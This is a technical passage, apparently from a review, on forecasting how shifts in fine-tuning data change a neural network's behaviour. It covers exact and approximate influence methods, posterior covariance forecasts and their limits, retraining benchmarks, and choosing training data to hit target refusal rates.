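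The researchers tested SOURCE on networks with up to 120 million weights, typically using six checkpoints. In one test, they trained networks for only three passes over the data. SOURCE did best on these unfinished networks. Classical influence functions did worse than TracIn, a simpler method that adds up gradient inner products at several checkpoints, although they had done better on networks close to convergence. SOURCE also did well when training had two stages with different data. Before a fine-tuning run, a developer has no checkpoints from it, but can use the one-segment version with the starting weights and the planned learning rate and number of steps.

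*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) made the exact calculation practical for much larger models. The method fixes the starting parameters and the order of the examples, so that only the data can change the result, and computes the exact derivative of a test loss with respect to the weight on each training example. Ilyas and Engstrom tested its predictions by removing random 1% subsets of the data and retraining. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses on an instruction-tuning task was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than chance. For a small image classifier, the correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods.

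The calculation uses the gradients and curvature at every step of the actual run, so it does not assume that training is lazy. It does require the final result to change smoothly with the weights assigned to the data, and some standard training procedures must be modified to achieve this. In these tests, a first-order forecast was nearly perfect for a 1% change in the data, so the earlier methods did poorly mainly because they approximated the derivative badly.

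MAGIC cannot replace the first fine-tuning run, because it has to differentiate through one. The derivative for one observable takes about as much compute as the training itself, according to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), which develops a version that needs less compute to handle many test questions at once. After fine-tuning once on the refusal pairs, a developer could use MAGIC to predict how any small selection of them changes the refusal rate on harmless questions, provided the refusal score is smooth.

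## How large a data shift the forecast can bear

MAGIC's first-order forecasts were nearly perfect when 1% of the training data changed, but fine-tuning often changes a much larger share. The forecast −h · nβ · Cov(φ, ΔL) is linear in the data shift h, and the true response usually deviates from it as h grows. For the posterior, an exact formula for any h shows how the linear forecast errs and provides a way to check it before relying on it.

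### The exact formula

Because a data shift only reweights the settings of the weights, by the factor exp(−nβhΔL), an average in the shifted posterior is a weighted average in the old one:

⟨φ⟩_h = ⟨φ · exp(−nβhΔL)⟩ / ⟨exp(−nβhΔL)⟩.

Brackets without a subscript are averages in the posterior for the old data. The formula holds for every h from 0 to 1, under the same conditions as the fluctuation–response identity. Expanding the exponentials in powers of h gives

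⟨φ⟩_h = ⟨φ⟩ − nβh Cov(φ, ΔL) + ½(nβh)² κ + …

κ = ⟨(φ − ⟨φ⟩)(ΔL − ⟨ΔL⟩)²⟩.

The first two terms are the linear forecast. The number κ is the third joint cumulant of φ, ΔL and ΔL, and the second derivative of the average at h = 0 is (nβ)²κ. κ is positive if φ tends to be high in the disturbed copies whose ΔL is far from average in either direction. As the data change, Cov(φ, ΔL) changes at the rate −nβκ.

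This is the first term that includes interactions between examples. ΔL is an average over the new examples, so κ is an average over all pairs of them. A pair contributes when φ varies with the product of the two examples' loss fluctuations.

In the one-weight model, with nβ = 100, κ is 0.0001 and the second-order term is h²/2. All later terms vanish, so the average loss on the new data is exactly

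0.505 − h + h²/2.

At h = 1, the new data have replaced all the old data. The linear forecast is 0.505 − 1 = −0.495, which is impossible because the loss is half of a square and so cannot be negative. The true loss is 0.005, so the forecast correctly predicts a fall but makes it twice as large as it is.

### Checking whether the draws cover the new posterior

A developer can apply the exact formula to draws they already have by giving each disturbed copy the weight exp(−nβhΔL). The result is a weighted average of observed values of φ, so it can never be a negative loss or a probability above 1. But it is unreliable if a few copies get nearly all the weight.

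The usual measure of this problem is the effective number of draws, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It equals the number of draws when all the weights are equal, and 1 when a single draw has all the weight. If ΔL is roughly normal, a short calculation gives the effective share of the draws. Let

σ = nβh · sd(ΔL),

where sd is the standard deviation in the old posterior. Apart from a constant that cancels, the average weight is exp(σ²/2) and the average squared weight is exp(2σ²). The effective share is the square of the first divided by the second, which is exp(−σ²).

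| σ | Effective share | Effective number out of 400 independent draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 366 |
| 1 | 37% | 147 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 7 |
| 3 | 0.01% | fewer than 1 |

If ΔL is normally distributed, σ is also the number of standard deviations by which its average falls when the data change. At σ = 3, only about one in 740 draws from the old posterior has a ΔL as low as the new posterior's average.

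This gives a natural scale for the size of a data shift, which h alone does not. At nβ = 30 and sd(ΔL) = 0.2, replacing 5% of the data gives σ = 0.3. Replacing all of it gives σ = 6, and no realistic number of draws would be enough. If the new data resemble the old so closely that sd(ΔL) is only 0.01, even full replacement gives σ = 0.3.

A small σ also limits the error of the linear forecast. A covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations, so the forecast change in φ is at most σ · sd(φ). *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (Plummer, 2026) proves the corresponding bound for a change in β. By the same argument applied to κ, the second-order term is at most about 0.7σ² · sd(φ) when ΔL is roughly normal. Suppose the probability of refusing a harmless question has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across the disturbed copies,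 and σ is 0.3. The second-order term is then at most about 0.6 points, which is tolerable for a forecast rise of three points.

The forecast can still be good when σ is large. In the one-weight model, the average of w moves from 0 to h, exactly as the linear rule predicts, even at h = 1, where σ is 10 and the effective share is exp(−100). Raising nβ from 100 to 10,000 multiplies σ by ten without changing the error in the forecast loss. The average responds linearly because the loss is quadratic and the observable is linear in the weight, which is roughly the case in the lazy regime.

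Reweighting does much worse here. Among 400 draws, w would almost never exceed 0.3. The new-data loss at w = 0.3 is 0.245, so the reweighted estimate at h = 1 would be about 50 times the true value. A large σ therefore shows that the old draws do not cover the new posterior, but not whether the response is linear.

The developer can check how large a shift the forecast can bear by sampling again at a larger h, which still requires no retraining. The fluctuation–response identity holds at every h, so the total change in φ is the integral of the slope −nβ Cov_h(φ, ΔL) from 0 to h. In the one-weight model, the slope is −1 at h = 0 and 0 at h = 1. Their average, −0.5, is the exact change in the loss.

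### A second region of good weights

Two separate sets of weights can fit the old data well but behave differently on the new data. A data shift can then move nearly all the posterior probability from one set to the other, and the linear forecast may give almost no sign of it.

Suppose two regions have equal volume, with negligible variation within each, and nβ = 300. The old-data loss is 0.02 lower in the first region, but ΔL is 0.2 lower in the second. The mixture loss in the second region minus that in the first is 0.02 − 0.2h, so the odds in favour of the second region are exp(−6 + 60h). Let φ be 1 in the second region and 0 in the first, so its average is the second region's probability.

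| Data shift h | Linear forecast | True probability of the second region |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.047 |
| 0.10 | 0.017 | 0.500 |
| 0.15 | 0.025 | 0.953 |
| 0.20 | 0.032 | 0.9975 |

At h = 0.2, the forecast is that the second region's probability rises by three percentage points, but that region in fact now holds most of the probability. Including the second-order term raises the forecast probability only to about 0.21. Adding further terms does not correct the forecast, because the series converges only for h below about 0.11.

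The formula exp(−σ²) doesn't reveal the problem either. Across both regions sd(ΔL) is 0.01, so σ is only 0.6 at h = 0.2 and the formula gives an effective share of 70%. The true share is 0.25%, because a draw from the second region gets about 160,000 times the weight of a draw from the first. ΔL takes only two values here, so its distribution is far from normal. Computing the effective number from the actual weights is safer, but works only if some draws come from the second region. A set of 400 independent draws from this posterior has a 37% chance of including none.

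A local sampler will not find the second region if it is too far away. With γ = 300 and a distance of 1 between the regions, the Gaussian around w* reduces the odds of the second region by a further factor of exp(150). All the draws then come from the first region, the measured σ may be tiny, and the method forecasts no change.

That forecast is correct for the local posterior, which stays in the first region even after the data shift. It may also be correct for a short fine-tuning run, which has little time to cross a barrier in the loss. It fails for a run that reaches the other region. The draws can't be used to tell whether a run will do so, so a small σ is reassuring only if training stays near w*.

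Elliott and Murfet ran into this problem with the Ising model, a simulated magnet in which each spin tends to align with its neighbours. On a 20 × 20 grid, they drew 20,000 samples at each temperature and measured the covariance between a single spin and the magnetisation of larger regions. At low temperature the measured covariances collapsed because the simulation had become stuck in one of two states, with the spins either nearly all up or nearly all down. The true equilibrium includes both states, so its covariances are large. Elliott and Murfet compare this to sampling a network's posterior within a single basin of the loss.

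### Large responses near a transition

In the two-region example, the response is steepest at h = 0.1, where the regions are equally probable. At that point, replacing one more percentage point of the data raises the probability of the second region by about 15 percentage points, and the susceptibility is about 100 times its value at h = 0. A forecast made at h = 0.1 would have the correct slope but would soon overshoot, because the probability cannot exceed 1.

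Plummer looked for peaks of this kind in three small models whose weights the data do not uniquely determine. He varied β and kept the data fixed, but the mathematics is nearly the same. Raising β by 10% has the same effect on the posterior as adding 10% more copies of every training example, so an observable's response is again a covariance, this time with the log-likelihood of the data. Higher derivatives again involve higher cumulants.

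One of the models was a two-layer network with 10 hidden units, trained to imitate another network. Plummer sampled its posterior over a wide range of β and computed the effective number of active hidden units in each sample. This number fell as β rose and redundant units became inactive. Its variance, multiplied by β, peaked where configurations with different numbers of active units coexisted in the posterior. Another model, a mixture of two Gaussians, had a similar peak where the posterior was settling on one arrangement of the components. The third, a regression with a matrix of limited rank, had one where the rank dropped.

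These experiments support the general link between transitions and large fluctuations, but they do not show how often changing the data takes a large network through a transition. Plummer calls the experiments illustrative, and they depended on a sampler that could move between the competing configurations.

A transition can also be gradual. Instead of two distant regions trading places, a single minimum can flatten and then split in two. Physicists describe this with a simple loss for one coordinate q of the weights:

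r q²/2 + u q⁴/4 − hq.

Here r is the curvature at q = 0, u is a positive constant, and h is the strength of a push on q. The minimum lies where rq + uq³ = h. If r is positive and the push is weak, the cubic term is negligible and q ≈ h/r, so the susceptibility, 1/r, grows without limit as r approaches zero. At the critical point, where r = 0, the minimum is at q = (h/u)^(1/3). The response is then not linear in h even for weak pushes, and a push eight times as strong only doubles it.

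The linear rule becomes less useful well before the critical point. With u = 1 and r = 0.01, the linear rule predicts that a push of h = 0.01 will move q by 1, but the actual minimum is at q = 0.2. The rule starts to fail when h is about r^(3/2)/√u, which is 0.001 here. As r shrinks, the response to a weak push grows, but the range of pushes for which the rule holds shrinks faster.

Posterior fluctuations keep the slope finite at r = 0. With u = 1 and nβ = 100, the variance of q is about 0.068 and the slope is about 6.8. For h = 0.01, σ is 0.26 and the linear forecast of 0.068 is sound. For h = 0.1, σ is 2.6 and the forecast of 0.68 is well above the minimum at 0.46. The check on σ detects this failure because the sampler explores the whole flattened region.

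Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, tested these laws in models small enough to solve. They studied invariant learning, which aims to make a model rely on features that stay predictive in every training environment and ignore shortcuts that work only in some. A penalty suppresses the shortcut, and the model stops using it once the penalty reaches a critical strength. One model multiplied a single input by two weights, and the other was a network with eight inputs and one smooth hidden unit.

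The researchers found the equilibrium weights with and without a small push, using five random seeds for the network. The response along the critical direction was inversely proportional to the distance from the critical strength, both below and above it, as predicted. At the critical strength, the response was proportional to the cube root of the push. The time the weights took to settle was also inversely proportional to the distance from the critical strength. A fine-tuning run of fixed length would therefore complete less of the predicted change near the critical strength, where that change is largest.

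Not every observable has such a large response. In the two-weight model, reliance on the feature is the product of the weights, which is proportional to q² near the transition. The response of this product to a small push applied directly to it can stay finite while the response of q diverges.

These were equilibria of noiseless gradient descent, and the push was a term added to the loss. In the two-weight model, however, some data shifts amount to the same thing. With squared error, the loss depends on the data through a, the average of input times label, and m, the average squared input. Without the shortcut penalty, but with weight decay of strength μ on each weight, the exact solution of Wang, He and Cui for positive a reduces to

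product of the weights = (a − μ)/m if a exceeds μ, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose μ = 0.2 and m = 2.25, with a = 0.15 in the old data and a = 0.5 in the new data. The model trained on the old data alone does not use the feature, and both the true slope and the classical influence function are zero there, so the forecast is no change for any h. But once the new data make up more than about 14% of the mixture, the model starts to use the feature, and at full replacement the product reaches 0.133. A first-order forecast can therefore miss a newly learned behaviour entirely, even when the loss is smooth and the weights never jump between regions.

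### Removing groups of training examples

Most direct evidence about large data changes comes from classical influence functions and from removing data. Removing a group that makes up a fraction p of the data is a data shift with negative h. The remaining data have the distribution (1−h)q + hq′, where q′ is the group's distribution and h = −p/(1−p). Removing a quarter of the data gives h = −1/3, and removing half gives h = −1.

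In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) removed groups of 0.25% to 25% of the training data and retrained the model. They used logistic regression on five datasets, whose tasks included detecting spam, recognising digits and predicting hospital readmissions. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups, many of them chosen to make the forecast fail. Some contained examples with similar features or gradients, and others contained examples that all pushed the same test prediction in the same direction.

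The forecasts were often far off on the size of the actual changes, but they ranked the groups well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. They usually underestimated the effect of removing a group. The main exception was groups whose removal lowered the loss on a test example. Forecasts for adding a group tend to be too large.

This bias arises because the forecast divides the group's gradient by the curvature of the full training loss. Removing the group also removes its share of that curvature, so the weights move further than forecast. If the group supplies a fraction c of the curvature along a direction, the weights move about 1/(1−c) times as far as forecast in that direction, which is 1.25 times for c = 0.2 and 5 times for c = 0.8. Adding a group that increases the curvature by a fraction c reduces the movement to 1/(1+c) of the forecast.

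Rankings stay accurate if c is similar for all the groups, but it need not be. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial data on which the influence forecast could have the opposite sign to a more accurate forecast that updates the curvature. They could not explain why the influence forecast did so much better on real datasets than their theory guaranteed. Rankings were also good for naturally occurring groups. For a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, they grouped examples by the crowdworker who had written them, and the rank correlations were between 0.77 and 0.86.

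A correct ranking may be enough for a developer comparing candidate datasets, but not for a forecast in percentage points. Logistic regression with a penalty on the weights also has a single minimum, so these experiments could not produce a jump between regions.

*On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) adds the next term of the expansion. This term depends on how the group's average curvature differs from that of the whole dataset, and it includes interactions between pairs of examples. Its size grows with the square of the group's share of the data, so it is negligible for a single example in a large dataset but can matter for a large group.

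In tests that removed between 1.6% and 60% of the data, the second-order term helped most when the groups were large or the examples in them were similar. For logistic regression on handwritten digits, it made little difference for small random groups, but it almost always improved the correlation between the predicted effect and the effect of actual retraining by more than 40% when over 36% of the examples were removed at random. When all the removed examples showed the same digit, it improved the correlation by at least 15% at every group size, because similar examples push the weights in the same direction. The number of examples removed is therefore a poor guide to the size of the disturbance.

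For a neural network with two hidden layers, both versions underestimated the effects, and neither correlated significantly with retraining at any group size. Because the forecasts failed even for small groups, nonlinearity in the size of the shift probably isn't the whole explanation. MAGIC's success with exact derivatives suggests that a badly approximated derivative is a more likely cause of the failures for small groups.

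Interactions also make it harder to find the examples behind a side effect. To first order, the most influential group of 100 consists of the 100 most influential examples. With pairwise terms, a different group can have a larger effect. Basu and colleagues searched for such groups in artificial data and found some that scored higher than groups chosen by ranking examples individually, especially when the groups were large. They calculated these scores with the second-order formula rather than by retraining the model.

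*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) develops an estimate that includes interactions between examples. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) divides groups into clusters because a single total can hide differences within a group. It uses the PBRF, not retraining, as its reference for the true effect.

With posterior samples, a developer can compute the second-order term without a Hessian, because κ can be calculated from the values of φ and ΔL already recorded for each disturbed copy. If ΔL is roughly normal and φ is unrelated to it, 400 independent draws give the second-order term a random error of about 0.035σ² · sd(φ), compared with 0.05σ · sd(φ) for the linear term. For σ up to about 1, the correction is no noisier than the linear forecast, and a correction as large as that forecast is a clear reason not to trust it.

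## What retraining tests have found

The most direct check on a forecast is to change the training data, train again and compare the results. This is straightforward for an ordinary Bayesian model, because refitting it gives the new posterior. *poscosea* (2026) compares the covariance estimate with refits that leave out one observation at a time. In all three cases, the estimated and actual changes correlated strongly. Results are more mixed for neural networks, where the forecast also depends on imperfect sampling and on a training process that only loosely resembles a posterior.

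Leaving out one example at a time is rarely practical for neural networks. A training set may have 50,000 examples, and the effect of removing any one is usually smaller than the difference between two training runs on the same data. Researchers therefore train on random subsets of the data.

### The linear datamodelling score

Suppose a method gives each training example i a score τ_i, which estimates how much including that example changes the loss on one test example. For the covariance method, τ_i is −Cov(φ, ℓ_i), where φ is the test loss. The forecast for a network trained on a subset S is the sum of the scores of its members:

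G(S) = Σ τ_i, over the examples i in S.

To test the forecasts, researchers draw many random subsets of the training data, all the same size, train a network on each, and record its actual loss on a test example. The linear datamodelling score is the rank correlation between the forecast and actual losses across the subsets, averaged over many test examples. It is 1 if the forecasts always put the subsets in the right order and about 0 if they are no better than chance. Park and colleagues introduced the score in 2023. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) says it has become the standard test of such methods.

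The score doesn't measure the size of the change. If the forecast losses for four subsets are 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, and the actual losses are 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2, the score is a perfect 1, although the actual differences are 30 times as large as the forecast ones.

Retraining on random halves of the data also doesn't test targeted changes to the training data, such as adding refusals. Suppose a tenth of 47,500 training images show cats. In a random half of the images, the share of cats will be 10%, give or take about 0.14 percentage points, so the test provides almost no evidence about what would happen if the share rose to 15%. And because every subset comes from the old data, the test never introduces a new kind of example.

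Adding up individual scores also leaves out interactions between training examples. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that two different accounts of how examples combine can give the same individual scores, and so the same additive forecasts. Both accounts then get the same linear datamodelling score.

### Image classifiers

Kreer and colleagues used this score to compare the Bayesian influence function with EK-FAC, gradient similarity and TRAK. Gradient similarity is the plain inner product of two loss gradients. TRAK compresses gradients by random projection and then approximately corrects for curvature.

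The researchers used a ResNet-9, an image classifier with about 2 million weights, and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They set aside 2,500 images for a short warm-up phase, leaving 47,500 for training. They scored all of these images or a smaller set drawn from them. They then trained 100 networks from scratch on random subsets containing 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the scored images, and measured the loss on each of the 10,000 test images. They repeated the whole procedure five times with different random seeds.

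The Bayesian influence function did about as well as EK-FAC. It did slightly worse when the set of scored images was large, though within the margin of error, and slightly better when the set was small. Both consistently beat gradient similarity and TRAK. The comparison with TRAK means little, because TRAK usually averages over several trained networks and here it had only one. All the methods did better on smaller sets.

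Kreer and colleagues consider two explanations for the advantage on small sets. The covariance may reflect features of the loss that gradients and curvature do not, or EK-FAC's approximations may reduce its accuracy more on small sets. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

One limit on what the result can show about forecasting is the length of training. The researchers computed the influence scores from a network trained for eight passes over the data, but trained the comparison networks for only one. With batches of 1,024 images, a single pass over half of the full set takes about 23 steps. The forecast therefore came from fluctuations around a well-trained network, while the test measured what happened early in training.

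The other detail is that Kreer and colleagues define the score as a correlation across *test images* within each subset, averaged over the subsets, whereas the standard version is a correlation across subsets for each test image. Some images are hard to classify whatever the network has trained on. If image A always has a loss near 0.1 and image B near 2, a method that always forecasts a higher loss for B will rank them correctly without using any information about the effect of the training data. If the researchers computed the score as they defined it, the score partly measures how well each method predicts the difficulty of the test images.

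### Why the scores varied between seeds

The scores differed substantially across the five repeats, but within each repeat the Bayesian influence function, EK-FAC and gradient similarity agreed with one another. Kreer and colleagues suggest that the linear datamodelling score may be an unreliable way to judge such methods, or that influence functions in general may fail to capture the actual effects of individual training examples.

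Later work lends some support to the first reading. Vary and colleagues measured how much the test loss varies between networks trained on the *same* subset, and compared this with how much the average loss varies between subsets. Let λ be the ratio of the first variance to the second. If researchers train R networks on each subset and average their losses, the expected correlation is

observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R).

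This formula applies to the ordinary correlation, but rank correlations shrink in much the same way. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the median λ was 3.43. At that value, with one network per subset, as in Kreer and colleagues' experiment, even a perfect forecast would have a correlation of just under 0.5.

| Task and network | λ | Highest possible correlation, 1 run per subset | Highest possible correlation, 5 runs per subset |
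|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10), ResNet-9 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Matching questions to answers (QNLI), BERT | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Wikipedia text (WikiText-2), GPT-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The noise also makes scores unstable. All 10,000 test losses in a comparison come from the same 100 networks, so a single network that happens to turn out badly can affect thousands of them. Averaging over test images does not remove such errors. They affect every method being compared, which would explain why the methods' scores rose and fell together.

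The figures in the table are for the standard score and Vary and colleagues' training settings, so they may not fit Kreer and colleagues' networks exactly. They also don't rule out the second reading, since noise in the test can make it hard to identify either a good or a bad forecast. To tell the two readings apart, Vary and colleagues train at least two networks on each subset, estimate the noise from the differences between them, and subtract its contribution. On CIFAR-10, this correction with two networks per subset removed much of the error that remained when they only averaged 20 networks per subset. They applied the correction to EK-FAC, TRAK and two other methods, but not to the Bayesian influence function.

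### Fine-tuning a small language model

Kreer and colleagues also ran a test closer to forecasting the effect of fine-tuning. They started with a partly pretrained version of Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights. They made 4,096 training sequences of 1,024 tokens each from English Wikipedia articles, then fine-tuned 100 copies of the model, each on a random half of the sequences. They forecast the copies' losses on 256 other Wikipedia sequences.

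The last column of the table converts each score into the share of random pairs that the method would order correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The conversion assumes that forecast and actual losses are roughly jointly normal.

| Method | Score | Standard deviation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 | 57% |
| Gradient similarity | 0.198 | 0.109 | 57% |
| Bayesian influence function | 0.110 | 0.112 | 54% |

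The Bayesian influence function scored 0.110, half as high as EK-FAC, with the best sampler settings found in a wide search. None of the methods did well. Noise between training runs is unlikely to be the main reason if Pythia-14M resembles the GPT-2 model in Vary and colleagues' tests, where using a single run per subset lowers the correlation by only about 15%.

It makes sense that gradient similarity did well, because the runs were short. With 2,048 sequences and batches of 256, each run took eight steps, too few for curvature to matter much. But short runs should have helped the Bayesian influence function as well. The sampler's pull towards the starting weights was strong, with γ/(nβ) = 62.5, so in any direction with curvature well below 62.5 the covariance should approximate a rescaled gradient inner product.

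The method may have scored low because the sampler moved only the attention weights, while fine-tuning changed all the weights. Random error in the measured covariances could also have lowered the score. Vary and colleagues show that noise in a method's forecasts lowers the correlation in the same way as noise in the retrained networks. Forecast noise with three times the variance of the signal would halve the score, which is about the size of the gap here. Averaging the covariances from several independent sets of chains would show whether random error is the cause.

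Kreer and colleagues also attribute the gap to the sampling, and they expect better samplers to close it. No one has shown this yet, and the older method did better in their only retraining test on a language model.

This test also used random halves of a single kind of text. The task was to predict which half would give a lower loss on a particular Wikipedia article, not whether training on Wikipedia would make the model worse at writing code.

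### Sparse and dense lattices

A test from November 2026 did change the kind of data. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* describes a transformer with 14.8 million weights that learned to predict patterns of filled and empty sites on a 16 × 16 grid. The researchers filled each site at random with probability p, then kept only the grids that *percolate*, meaning a connected path of filled sites runs from the bottom row to the top. The training data used values of p spread evenly between 0.35 and 0.6.

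The transformer reads the sites one at a time, starting from the bottom row, and predicts whether the next one is occupied. Most sites could be occupied or empty without affecting percolation. A few are critical, meaning that, given the sites already read, the grid can percolate only if that site is occupied. A model that has learned about percolation should therefore predict critical sites well.

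The researchers measured how the average loss on grids of density p would respond to a small increase in p, and separated out the contribution from critical sites. The full response, or susceptibility, was negative for sparse grids and positive for dense ones, changing sign near p = 0.475, the middle of the training range. It shrank towards zero as training went on. The researchers interpreted this as the model adjusting to the whole range of densities, and they learned little about percolation from it.

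The contribution from critical sites was positive at every density throughout training, and larger for sparser grids. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would learn about percolation faster from sparse grids.

Researchers tested the prediction by training new models on data weighted towards either low values of p (sparser grids) or high values (denser grids). They then gave each model the bottom eight rows of each of 16,384 grids and had it fill in the rest. They measured success by the average height of the tallest connected cluster, which is 16 if every completed grid percolates. As predicted, the models trained on sparser grids learned faster, and those trained on denser grids learned more slowly.

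This result comes from actual retraining on a deliberate data shift, but it is weak evidence for the forecasting rule. There were only two possible directions, so a random guess would have been right half the time. One might also have guessed this direction without any sampling, since a sparse grid has fewer routes to the top and so probably more sites that must be occupied. The susceptibility also concerns an average loss near one trained model, whereas the experiment measured how quickly new models learned a skill. The researchers interpret these two quantities as connected, but no formula converts one into the other.

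They also checked whether simpler measurements would have led to the same prediction. The loss did not rise or fall steadily with p, and the size of its gradient was too noisy to use. The inner product between the loss gradients at density p and at critical sites put the densities in a consistent order, but it changed sign twice while the model was learning about percolation. The susceptibility gave a cleaner signal, although a gradient calculation recovered part of that signal.

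### Measurements without retraining

Much of the work on susceptibilities uses them to study the inside of a trained network, without retraining it on changed data. Baker and colleagues, for example, studied a 3-million-weight transformer with two layers of eight attention heads each. (An attention head is a part of the network that moves information from earlier tokens to later ones.) For each head, they measured how the model's loss varied when only that head's weights moved, and how this variation related to the losses on code, legal opinions, scientific papers and other kinds of text.

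They then looked for patterns in the susceptibilities of 20,000 tokens from each dataset. The strongest pattern was common to all the heads and separated the ends of words from their beginnings. It accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. The next strongest separated the heads into two groups. One group matched the model's *induction circuit*, a set of heads that earlier work had identified by other means. These heads continue repeated sequences, so if "Prior Art" has appeared in a text, the model predicts "Art" after the next "Prior". The same grouping appeared in four separately trained models.

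These results show that the covariances carry reproducible information about a network's structure, but not that the network would respond to new data as forecast. None of the checks that Baker and colleagues list involves training on a shifted dataset, and the four models differed only in their random seeds. Truong similarly points out that a susceptibility is an average over sampled weights, so there is no continued training run to compare it with.

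In one check, they plotted the average susceptibility of individual tokens against the susceptibility for the whole dataset, for each head and dataset. Because they had mixed in only 10% of the new data, the slope should be 10, and they found 9.794, with a correlation of 0.958. Both quantities are covariances from the sampler, and the relation between them follows from the linearity of covariance. The close match therefore shows that sampling error was modest. It does not test the size of the forecast, because the match would have been just as close if retraining changed the model ten times as much as forecast, or not at all.

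These forecasts would also be hard to test by retraining, because each one concerns the average loss when only a single head's weights change, whereas ordinary training changes all the weights together.

*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to Pythia-14M. It measured the susceptibilities of 780,000 tokens in context and found 510 interpretable clusters, such as one for the exponent 2 in mathematical expressions. About half of the clusters matched features found by sparse autoencoders, a different tool for finding patterns inside a network, so this too is agreement between two ways of examining a trained model.

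A second experiment in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* comes closer to an outside check. The researchers trained a small transformer to predict the motion of 64 colliding particles. Early in training, the susceptibility of its attention heads to data with more forceful collisions was positive, meaning that such data would raise their loss. It turned negative just as the model's errors on colliding particles, which the researchers measured independently, began to fall rapidly. But they did not retrain the model on data with more collisions. When they let all the weights move, the susceptibility stayed flat even as the errors fell.

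### Sign, ranking and magnitude

A forecast can be right about the direction of a change, the order of several changes, or their size. The best evidence so far is about direction. It includes the percolation test and an experiment in which Wang and colleagues used susceptibilities to reweight their reward model's training data. They aimed to improve accuracy on questions where the style of the answers is misleading, while reducing it on questions where style helps. After retraining, accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points on the first kind and fell by 14.0 on the second, averaged over five runs.

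The covariance method matched EK-FAC at ranking on a small image classifier but did clearly worse on a small language model. Both tests used random subsets, so neither shows how well the method would rank candidate fine-tuning datasets of different kinds.

None of these experiments on neural networks compares the size of the forecast change, −h · nβ · Cov(φ, ΔL), with the size of the change after retraining. Accurate rankings can't replace this comparison, since Koh and colleagues found that predictions can rank changes accurately and still get their sizes badly wrong.

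A proper test of whether forecasts get the size of a change right would be practical for a small model. Suppose a developer finds five data shifts with forecast changes in the refusal rate of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 percentage points, and fine-tunes 20 models on each. If the refusal rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, each average will have a standard error of about 1.1 points. A line fitted to the actual changes against the forecast changes would then have a slope with a standard error of about 0.18. The slope would be 1 if the forecasts were accurate and 0.5 if they were twice as large as the real changes, and 100 short runs would be enough to distinguish the two.

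## Running the forecast backwards to choose training data

So far, the forecast has predicted how a change in the training data will change behaviour. Developers often have the reverse problem, where they know which change in behaviour they want, such as fewer refusals of harmless questions, and need training data that will produce it. Patterning looks for such data by solving the first-order forecast for the weights on the training examples. Wang and Murfet (2026) tried this on small transformers in *Patterning*, and Wang and colleagues then applied it to their 9-billion-parameter reward model. Both studies retrained models on the altered data, so they also test the forecasts.

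### From a target to a set of weights

Training example j has weight ρ_j = 1 + αs_j in the loss, where s_j sets how much to favour that example and the strength α scales every s_j. The s_j sum to zero, so the total weight stays the same.

Example j now makes up a fraction ρ_j/n of the data instead of 1/n, which is a data shift of αs_j/n towards copies of that example. Such a shift changes the average of an observable φ_i at the rate nβX_ij, where X_ij is the susceptibility of φ_i to example j. Adding up the examples gives

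change in the average of φ_i ≈ αβ Σ_j X_ij s_j.

The susceptibilities form a matrix X with a row for each observable and a column for each example. With three observables and thousands of examples, countless sets of weights give the same forecast. The Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse X⁺ picks the set that changes the weights least, in the sense of the smallest sum of squares. If d is the list of desired changes and no row of X is a combination of the others,

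s = X⁺d = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹d.

The forecast change is then αβd.

Here is a case with four training examples and two refusal rates, measured in percentage points:

| Susceptibility of | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmful requests | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Refusals of harmless questions | 3 | −1 | 1 | −3 |

Each row averages to zero, as it should over the old data. Suppose the developer wants one point more refusals of harmful requests and no change for harmless questions, so d = (1, 0). The diagonal entries of XXᵀ are 20 and the other two are 16, and the formula gives

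s = (1/12, 1/4, −1/4, −1/12).

With α = β = 1, the weights are 1.08, 1.25, 0.75 and 0.92. The weights of examples 2 and 3 change most, even though examples 1 and 4 have susceptibilities three times as large, because examples 1 and 4 move both refusal rates together. If the developer had set the weights in proportion to the first row alone, refusals of harmless questions would have risen 0.8 points for every one-point rise in refusals of harmful requests.

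No choice of weights can meet some combinations of targets. Suppose the developer also cares about arithmetic accuracy, whose susceptibilities to the four examples are 0, −2, 2 and 0. The weights above would lower it by one point. If the developer adds arithmetic as a third row with a target of zero, the three targets cannot all be met. The new row equals the second minus the first, so arithmetic accuracy always changes by the change in harmless refusals minus the change in harmful ones. The pseudo-inverse then gives weights whose predicted effects are as close as possible to the targets.

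Getting any closer would require different examples. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) explores creating them by rewriting the responses in influential examples. It uses the local posterior to check whether the loss on a rewritten response correlates more strongly with the target loss than the loss on the original response does.

### Why small errors can produce large weights

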